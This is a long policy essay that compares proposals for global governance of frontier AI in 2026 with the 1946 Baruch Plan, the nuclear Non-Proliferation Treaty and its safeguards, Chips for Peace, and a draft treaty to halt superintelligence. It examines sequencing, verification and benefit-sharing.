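Britain did not sign the call when it was published, but it has a similar plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a worldwide agreement on AI. He argued that Britain's relations with the European Union, the United States and China made it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

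Staying off the Norwegian and Finnish list may help Britain in this role, since Washington opposes the kind of institution that the signatories want to explore. Britain has still promised to work with Norway on AI security and international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It has given up little at home so far. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law.

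The Compact can limit what the two leading powers' laboratories do only if both powers join. The G20 works by consensus, so either could block it there. An agreement among the other members could still have some effect, because countries with large markets can make testing a condition of selling AI to their citizens. American companies would probably rather run the tests than lose European customers. But rules on sales do not cover a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, which is where it would use AI to build stronger AI.

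G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami in mid-December 2026, after which Britain takes over the presidency. If they repeat the ministers' sentence on sovereignty, Burnham will have to start from a text that favours national policies over common ones. Leaving it out would give him more room to propose common policies, though Washington would still object to new bodies.

### Developing countries' priorities in Geneva

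Missing out on AI is a more immediate worry for many developing countries than losing control of it. Their concerns were prominent before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The Dialogue brings governments, companies, academics and civil society together to discuss AI, but it cannot impose rules on them.

Ambassador Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the two co-chairs, said that frontier developers were concentrated in two countries and that developing countries feared falling too far behind to ever catch up. He also thought that AI could be "a great equalizer" for many countries. His co-chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, said that some countries had strong infrastructure and research while others still struggled with internet connections. Both spoke in a UN News interview reprinted in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance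 amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026).

These governments therefore tend to put access to computing, data and skills ahead of limits on frontier models. A clinic without a reliable connection, for example, does not benefit from a safer frontier model. But poor countries also have the least protection if something goes wrong, because few can test foreign models or quickly repair systems that attackers use those models to damage.

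The signatories of the Norway-Finland call, including Kenya and South Africa, said that governments should strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address in September (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). A slower pace might help poor countries catch up, but only if they used the time to build infrastructure and rich countries did not respond by withholding their best systems from other countries. It would also delay any medical advances, which poor countries may need most.

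Developing countries have little to give up in frontier AI, so their policies reveal less about their values than richer countries' policies do. They can offer votes at the UN, growing markets and, in some cases, minerals or cheap energy. It is in their interest to trade these for access to frontier AI, and the countries that have it can agree out of self-interest too.

### Whether position in the race explains policy

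A country's position in the AI race explains these differences better than its stated values do, because governments state nearly the same values. American, Chinese, Norwegian and British leaders have all spoken in favour of human control or broad benefits, yet they support very different policies. The leading country protects its freedom of action and tries to keep its rival behind, while the rival wants access and a forum in which it has influence. Countries without frontier AI companies want rules for the countries that have them, and the poorest countries want a share of the technology.

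| Arrangement | Who accepted it | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | The United States | American chip sellers and Chinese buyers |
| G20 statement | The G20's ministers | Nobody |
| White House accord | AI companies | Those companies |
| US-China incident channel | Both, by the White House's account | Both, but only slightly |
| Norway-Finland call | 20 countries and the European Commission | Mainly American and Chinese developers |
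| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Mainly American and Chinese developers |

According to Reuters, Trump said in early November that he didn't "mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China.

A country's position in AI does not explain several cases. The United States led in AI when it joined China and 26 other countries in the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which warned of possible catastrophic harm, and when it sponsored a UN resolution on safe AI in March 2024. Its position had hardly changed by February 2025, when, under a new president, it refused to sign a much milder statement in Paris. The repeated reversals on chips are hard to explain by position for the same reason.

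A country's position in AI also doesn't explain why Germany and Canada signed the Norway-Finland call while France and Japan did not. All four are American allies that trail far behind the two leaders. France may have wanted to protect Mistral, its best-known AI developer, but Canada signed even though it has its own developer, Cohere.

The European Union is a partial exception of a different kind. Its AI Act requires both European and foreign developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so the Union has placed a real burden on its own companies. But most of the companies that build such models are American or Chinese, so one would expect roughly this kind of law from the Union, given its position in the industry. China's domestic rules are more surprising, because China is trying to catch up with the United States and yet requires companies to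 pass a government review before they offer a chatbot to the public. No US federal law requires this. The Chinese review is largely about political content, so its motive is probably the government's wish to stay in control at home rather than concern for humanity.

A country's values are also hard to separate from its position in the AI race, because weak countries have always had more reason to favour international law. Norway may support common rules for AI because it has no frontier company, because it believes in such rules, or both. The evidence would be clearer if a country kept its policy after its position changed, but none has yet moved far enough in the race to test this.

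## The 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, yet its government proposed that an international body own the world's uranium and every plant that could make a bomb. This suggests that a country's lead in a technology does not alone determine its policy, since a government guided only by that lead would have kept its monopoly for as long as it could.

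The American offer to share control of atomic energy was less generous if the country's monopoly was about to end anyway. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that atomic weapons were uniquely destructive, that there was no adequate defence against them, and that no nation could keep them to itself. How much the United States would lose by sharing control therefore depended on how long its monopoly would otherwise last, and officials disagreed about that. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, expected it to last three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, usually said twenty, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

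### Why inspection was not enough

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, chaired the group, which also included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three industrial executives. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

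The consultants unanimously rejected the first idea they considered, a treaty that would ban atomic bombs and send inspectors to enforce the ban. Atomic power and atomic bombs require much the same work until a late stage, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to work out what its operators intended.

That would take many inspectors. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate of 300 for a single diffusion plant, one type of enrichment plant. The inspectors would have to check measuring instruments and accounts, question people of every rank, and track where scientists worked. They would also need to know as much as the people they were watching, because they couldn't look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Yet few gifted scientists would want to spend their careers auditing other people's work.

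The consultants gave even more weight to rivalry between states. If every country could lawfully build such plants, each would suspect the others of planning to make bombs, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

### An authority that would own the uranium

The consultants proposed making the activity itself illegal, whatever its purpose. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease all the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that alone would be a violation and a warning. A government might hide one site, but the consultants thought it could not hide a whole programme from mine to bomb.

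Countries could still use radioactive materials in medicine and run small research reactors and, in time, power stations. They would lease the fuel from the Authority, which would first "denature" it, or treat it so that it was unsuitable for bombs. Barnard and colleagues expected about half of all atomic power to come from such national or private reactors. They thought a country that seized the fuel from one of them would need two or three years to make a few weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such denaturing is not technically possible, though people then believed it was. This was a serious mistake, because much of the boundary between safe and dangerous activities depended on denaturing.

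The Authority would have had at most a token guard, so the consultants also planned for the possibility that a country would seize the plants on its own soil. They proposed to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized its share, the others could seize theirs and not be at a disadvantage. In 1946 the three main sites, Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos, were all in the United States, and Barnard and colleagues admitted that other nations' only protection was America's peaceful intentions or a secret programme of their own.

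The difficult part was getting from the American monopoly to this balance. The consultants left most of the timetable to negotiation. The Authority would first have to gain control of raw materials, which meant sending geologists into other countries. The United States would not have to stop making bombs at first, and would release its secrets in stages. Acheson's committee thought that the earliest disclosures might shorten a capable rival's five-year programme by up to a year.

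Barnard and colleagues assured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". They required that a failed plan leave a nation such as the United States relatively secure compared with any other, an advantage that two rivals could not both have. The spread of atomic plants would eventually have made the rivals roughly equal, but the United States would have been ahead until then.

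### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which had twelve member states. Baruch presented it on 14 June 1946. The Baruch Plan kept the Authority but differed from the consultants' version in several ways.

The best-known change in Baruch's plan was that the permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto in atomic matters, and violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which according to Zaidi and Dafoe might include atomic attack. *Faces to the Sun*, a Time article from the period, reported that the United States would give up its superiority step by step only if the other permanent members gave up this veto.

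Baruch also left mining and refining to private industry, subject to inspection or licensing. This made the plan more attractive to American business but weakened its main safeguard. If companies could legally mine uranium, finding a mine would no longer prove a violation, and inspectors would again have to track the uranium.

Baruch was also much more definite about the order of events. *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, an Australian diplomatic cable, quotes a passage that required states first to agree on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set punishments for breaking the rules. Only then would the United States stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Baruch insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as an early step.

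### Two sequences

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counter-proposal five days after Baruch's speech. It would have banned making or using atomic weapons and required states to destroy existing ones within three months after the treaty took effect. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would ensure that states kept the agreement. Both would answer to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply, and each state would punish violations under its own laws.

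| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | States set up controls, including a survey of uranium | States ban atomic weapons |
| When the United States stops making bombs | After the controls are working | When the treaty takes effect |
| When it gives up the bombs it has | Later, on terms in the treaty | Within three months |
| When the Soviet Union opens to outsiders | Near the start | No fixed time |
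| Who punishes a violation | Other states, with no veto | The violator's own courts |

If the Baruch Plan had collapsed a year after it began, the Soviet Union would already have shown foreigners where its uranium was, and perhaps much of its industry, while the United States would still have had its bombs and plants. The United States could also have stopped the process at any point before disarming and lost very little, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Soviet leaders would have had to trust that an American president who still held the only atomic bombs would later choose to give them up, which is a clear case of the commitment problem.

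Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have had no bombs after a year and no reliable way to know whether the Soviet Union was building some. It could have built new ones, since its plants would not have been under international control, but that would have taken time. Baruch said in the speech, as reproduced by the American Institute in Taiwan, that a country needs "a guarantee of safety" before it gives up a winning weapon. Gromyko's ban would have left dangerous plants under national control, the arrangement that Oppenheimer and the other consultants had concluded could not work.

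Each government wanted the other to accept the period of exposure. The veto received more attention, but Zaidi and Dafoe think it probably had no strategic value. If a great power had broken the treaty, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, which other states could have made without a Security Council vote.

Smaller steps might have reduced the danger to both sides. For example, the United States could have closed one plant when the survey had covered part of the Soviet Union, and another when it had covered more. It is harder to exchange knowledge this way, because a country cannot take back information about its mines or bomb designs after revealing it.

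### The vote and the Soviet bomb

Gromyko told a closed meeting on 24 July that the Soviet Union would not accept the American plan. Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which gives a Russian view, stresses that the proposed body would have decided by majority vote and that the majority "clearly belonged to the United States".

On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's ban on the veto by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto, so the ban still needed Soviet agreement.

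The talks continued without progress. The commission sent a third report to the UN Security Council in May 1948, and the Council took it up that June at its *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. This was much sooner than Groves had predicted, and it surprised most American planners. The General Assembly dissolved the commission in January 1952. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

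### Why the talks failed

One explanation for the failure of the talks is that Stalin was determined to have a bomb whatever the Americans offered. The Soviet Union sped up its programme after Hiroshima and did not pause it during the talks. University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that agreement was possible or desirable. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe think that Moscow never expected the United States to accept Gromyko's proposal and made it for propaganda. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a forum post that compares the episode with a proposed pause in AI development, also attributes the failure to Soviet fear of losing the chance to get the bomb. This explanation is probably right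 but incomplete. A government that wanted a fair agreement but doubted it would get one would also have kept working on a bomb, so the programme does not prove that Stalin would have refused every plan.

American bad faith is another explanation, and it fits some Americans much better than others. Oppenheimer and the other consultants seem to have believed in their plan. Baruch and his team thought their own plan was the most the United States could safely offer. They preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected American dominance to last for decades. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up any hope it had and was negotiating only for propaganda. Even Oppenheimer later asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks.

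Secrecy helps to explain why American officials were so confident that their atomic monopoly would last. Truman believed in early 1946 that it would last a long time, and Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this directly to Groves, who controlled much of the information. Groves based his forecast partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and he claimed in December 1945 that this effort controlled 97% of output. Because the effort was secret, few people could question his forecast. Other officials thought the Soviet economy was too damaged to support a bomb programme, but Zaidi and Dafoe report a rough calculation that Soviet economic output in 1946 was about 14 times the entire cost of the American project.

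Secrecy was less effective against the Soviet Union. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, notes Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies undermined the project's security. The scientific information the United States offered was therefore worth less to Stalin than Americans supposed. Public disclosure of the spying in February 1946 also reduced American support for sharing anything.

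RAND's 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance*, attributes the failure mainly to the plan itself. As Hatz reports, the study concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The study draws the lesson that rivals cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. The finished system would have ended the American lead, but the Soviet Union faced a long transition that preserved that lead, with no assurance that the last stage would ever come.

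In December 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes took a more flexible American plan to Moscow, in which a later stage could begin before an earlier one was complete. Some powerful and sceptical members of Congress, whom Byrnes had excluded from the planning, undermined the initiative. So the demand for a strict sequence came partly from American domestic politics.

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. That seems right for the second half of 1946, when neither government was seriously trying to address the other's fears. A fairer sequence might not have persuaded Stalin, but the sequence was the one cause that negotiators could have changed. Without that change, even sincere governments were very unlikely to reach an agreement.

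### An international monopoly on AI

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) revive the 1946 idea under the name International Monopoly, in which a single organisation would control the most advanced AI. They compare it with three alternatives: limiting the spread of the technology, closely monitoring every country's development of it, and domination by one country.

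Their main argument for a monopoly is that it would need less invasive monitoring than a treaty under which countries kept their own advanced projects. This matters because great powers have never accepted inspections as intrusive as those they ask of smaller countries. Inspection is even harder where AI overlaps with cyber weapons, because a cyber weapon loses most of its value once a rival knows about it, whereas inspectors can count a country's shells without reducing its arsenal.

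An international monopoly would simplify inspection less for AI chips than it would have for uranium. Under the consultants' plan, any unauthorised mine would have been a violation. An inspector would learn much less from finding a large data centre, because the same chips can run a customer-service chatbot or train a dangerous model. To tell which, the inspector would have to examine what the chips were doing, which is the kind of intrusion a monopoly was supposed to avoid. The organisation could instead own all the most advanced chips, but it would then control a resource on which ordinary businesses depend.

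Chips do offer some leverage. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that international control like that for nuclear technology may suit AI that is dangerous, requires substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that can be monitored. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point to bottlenecks in the supply of AI's inputs. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, as Hatz notes. Anyone can also copy a trained model once it is released, which isn't true of uranium. A monopoly would have to start before such a release, or accept that others would have every model released by then.

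Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a monopoly might erode national sovereignty. A country that joined one would give up the right to run its own frontier projects, whereas it could keep its laboratories if it only had to admit inspectors. Joint laboratories that worked alongside national ones would also require much less of a sacrifice. The United States government already controlled its atomic plants in 1946, but today it would have to buy or seize the most valuable parts of several private companies. The organisation itself might also become dangerous. The Atomic Development Authority could not have defended its plants against the countries around them, so its members would have kept ultimate control. An organisation with the only superintelligence might be able to overpower its members, so they would have to settle who controlled the organisation before it gained that power.

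The order of steps would be at least as hard to agree on as in 1946. If China had to open its data centres before American companies handed over their models, Chinese leaders would face much the same risk as Stalin did. If the companies had to go first, the United States would lose its lead before it could check for hidden Chinese projects. A small amount of cheating might also matter more. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the strategic value of AI varies by degree. A government could therefore gain by secretly keeping a somewhat better model than the one it handed over. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would be and see a benefit in collective restraint.

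Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to say whether a monopoly, a treaty with verification, or limits on the technology's spread would be most feasible. They find a strong precedent for only one kind of arrangement between states for powerful military technologies, which combines limits on spread with rules about use.

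## The non-proliferation treaty: restraint in exchange for access

The main precedent for limiting the spread of a dangerous technology is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, signed in July 1968 and in force since 1970. It is much less ambitious than the 1946 plan because it leaves bombs and uranium plants in national hands. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Almost every country has accepted these terms, although they let five countries keep their bombs.

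### The exchange, article by article

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

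Under Article I, the five armed states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. They give up little, because each already had reason to want fewer nuclear rivals. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes, but places no such duty on the armed states. It also forbids members to sell nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to a non-nuclear state unless the material will be under inspection.

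In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Members promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. Article V also offers non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at a price that excludes the cost of research. This offer now seems strange, but engineers then hoped to use such explosions to dig canals and harbours.

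Under Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline or limit on warheads. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that members must also bring the talks to a conclusion, but it set no date either.

| Promise | Who mainly has to keep it | Do inspectors check it? |
|---|---|---|
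| Not to spread nuclear weapons (Article I) | The five armed states | No |
| Not to acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) | All other members | Yes, under Article III |
| To share peaceful technology (Article IV) | Countries with nuclear industries | No |
| To negotiate disarmament (Article VI) | The five armed states | No |

Inspectors check only the promises of the non-nuclear states, partly because they can measure plutonium but not whether the nuclear states are negotiating disarmament in good faith. As a result, the non-nuclear states must keep a precise promise immediately, while the nuclear states have only a vague promise to fulfill at some later time.

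Many governments signed anyway because they would be safer if inspectors could confirm that their neighbours had given up the bomb too. The two superpowers also wanted the treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, think it became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an interest in limiting the number of nuclear states. The Soviet Union was especially anxious to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons through NATO.

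### Atoms for Peace and the atomic agency

The idea of offering access goes back to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb four years earlier, so secrecy no longer protected an American monopoly. Eisenhower proposed that governments with nuclear material contribute some of it to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957 to promote peaceful uses and check that nobody diverted its help to weapons. It never became the large fuel bank Eisenhower had described, because suppliers mostly dealt directly with their customers.

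The offer suited American interests because it let the United States keep its weapons, win customers for its reactors and gain influence over how those customers used them. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) credits the speech with laying the foundation for later laws and institutions on nuclear safety and non-proliferation, but adds that some people in developing countries think such benefit-sharing programmes have fallen short of their aims.

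Access could also help a country build a bomb. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in a 1974 nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion. India had never joined the treaty. The main suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on limits to nuclear exports. Some countries that had joined the treaty and accepted inspections then complained that these limits denied them technology Article IV had promised them.

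### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The agency's system of checks, known as safeguards, resembles a financial audit. A government declares its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it, and the plant's operator records everything that enters and leaves. Inspectors then measure what is there and calculate how much is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

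Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 350 kg. It should have 450 kg left. If inspectors find 447 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for, though small measurement errors might explain the gap.

The agency judges a gap against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country could make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Accounting alone cannot reliably detect a loss of this size at the largest plants. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs.

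The agency therefore also seals containers and puts cameras in storage areas, so that inspectors can tell whether anyone has moved material since their last visit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) quotes the agency's figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals. The agency monitors over 700 nuclear facilities.

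These methods work only where the agency knows to look. Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted inspections while it secretly tried to make a bomb, and inspectors discovered the scale of the effort only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that lets inspectors look for material a government has not declared. Countries can choose whether to adopt a protocol, and more than 140 have brought one into force.

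The agency also cannot force a country to stop enriching uranium. It estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% in June 2025. If enriched further, that would have been enough for about ten bombs, since 42 kg at that level contains 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly the amount needed for one. Inspectors could report the size of the stock, but other governments had to decide how to respond. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month.

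### What the treaty achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them in 2026: the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined; and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) counts 191 parties. Some gave up weapons they already had. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

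Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, credits the treaty with a central role in preventing proliferation. The treaty's contribution is hard to measure because many countries had other reasons not to build a bomb. West Germany and Japan had less need for one under American protection, and in the 1970s American pressure helped end secret work in South Korea and Taiwan. The treaty probably made restraint easier for such countries, since inspectors could reassure them about one another. It had much less effect on the governments that most wanted a bomb, which could refuse to join.

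Members can also leave. Article X lets a country withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It does not have to give back what it acquired as a member. Only North Korea has announced a withdrawal so far, but Iran may follow. Iranian MPs were debating an exit in mid-November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later, the head of the parliament's national security committee said that parliament could quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to *Fars* (2026) in Парламентская газета, the Russian parliament's newspaper.

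### Disarmament and the 2026 review conference

Many non-nuclear states complain that they have kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, while the nuclear-armed states have not given theirs up. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, mainly because Washington and Moscow agreed to reduce their arsenals. But all five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear-armed still have nuclear weapons 56 years after it came into force, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian forces expired in February 2026.

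The non-nuclear states gave up their best leverage in 1995. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of its members would decide how long to extend it. The non-nuclear states could have pushed for a short extension and made the next one depend on disarmament, but they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. They also cannot amend it without the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states.

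In 2017, 122 countries responded by adopting the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its members from possessing them. It came into force in 2021, and more than 70 countries have joined. No nuclear-armed state has, so for now the treaty binds only countries without nuclear weapons. Its supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons as unacceptable as chemical ones.

Members of the 1968 treaty normally meet every five years to review it. They last agreed on a final statement in 2010, and in May 2026 they failed to do so for the third time in a row, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts. According to the United Nations, the fourth removed or weakened earlier passages on the urgency of disarmament, the modernisation of arsenals and promises not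 to use nuclear weapons first. It also dropped a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

Even this weaker text failed because of a dispute over Iran. The United States said it had been ready to accept the fourth version and accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. Iran's representative objected that two nuclear-armed countries had attacked Iran and were misusing the conference. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to references to Iran's programme that Washington insisted on including. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the unwillingness of the treaty's five nuclear-armed states to discuss disarmament seriously.

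Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". That may be too strong, since every legal duty under the treaty remains in force. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that governments still strongly support the treaty in words but do too little to carry it out. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-armed states not to expect others to keep their promises if they did not keep their own.

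### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe adapts the nuclear exchange to frontier AI, with advanced computer chips in place of enriched uranium. Countries that joined Chips for Peace would make three commitments:

1. They would regulate frontier AI at home to a common safety standard.
2. The countries that gained most from frontier AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the developing world.
3. They would work together to keep non-members from building or obtaining dangerous systems, partly by controlling exports of chips and access to data centres.

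The benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the export controls would stop countries with lax rules from undercutting them. O'Keefe thinks such controls could work because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. An international body would set the standards, each government would write them into law, and outside experts and other members would check the results. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership and, with it, its supply of advanced chips.

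A country that does not lead in AI would get a share of the benefits, perhaps as cash or subsidised use of models, and a say in the form it took. This could improve on Article IV, which promises exchange without specifying how much anyone will receive. But India's reactor shows the danger of handing over equipment, and O'Keefe warns that a country might break the agreement and keep the chips or models it had received. The leading countries could avoid this by offering AI only as an online service, which they could switch off. Such a service would be worth less to the recipient than equipment of its own, because access would depend on the supplier's continuing goodwill.

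American policy has so far come closest to the third commitment. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule on chip exports that divided countries into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The rule limited other countries' access without obliging the United States to share the benefits of AI with them. The Trump administration withdrew it that May in favour of deals with individual countries.

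O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies. If it were, China would face the export controls without any of the benefits, and would have even more reason to build its own chip industry. Once it succeeded, it could supply countries the group had excluded, and the threat of expulsion would lose much of its force.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They propose the halt because they think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe.

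The draft limits the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model of December 2024. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using more powerful models that already existed, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

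To make these limits enforceable, governments would have to move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities within 120 days. A group counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Banned training would therefore be impractical on a small undeclared group of chips.

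Better algorithms would weaken this safeguard. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years, 16 chips could train a model in 27 days that would once have taken them two years. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a limit on computation last.

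The enforcement measures are stronger than those in the nuclear treaty. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. If a government tried to build superintelligence, other members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. These measures would also apply to countries that never joined, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that treaties bind only those who consent. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence, but a country that considered its project harmless would regard such an attack as aggression.

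Recent progress has outdated part of the draft. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could do little to help create superintelligence, so they concentrated on preventing the training of new ones. They warned that if AI could automate much of its own development, inspectors would also have to monitor what existing models were doing, which would be more intrusive. AI now does much of this work, so a treaty negotiated today would probably need this closer monitoring from the start.

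### What countries that do not lead would get

The draft agreement is fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because the leading countries would face the same limits on training as everyone else. But it gives other countries much less control over the rules.

| | Non-proliferation treaty | Chips for Peace | Draft superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | No new nuclear-armed states | Safety rules for frontier AI | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP |
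| Do the leaders accept it too? | No, they keep their weapons | Yes | Yes |
| What other members get | Peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament talks | A share of the benefits of AI | Access to monitored chips and protection from superintelligence |
| Who can block changes | The five armed states and members of the agency's board | Not specified | The United States and China |
| What happens to a country that leaves | It gives three months' notice | It would probably lose access to chips | It gives 12 months' notice and loses its large groups of chips |

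Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council. They could invite others to its discussions and amend the agreement without a vote of the agreement's other members. A Brazilian laboratory that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The draft includes no programme for sharing the gains from AI with poorer countries.

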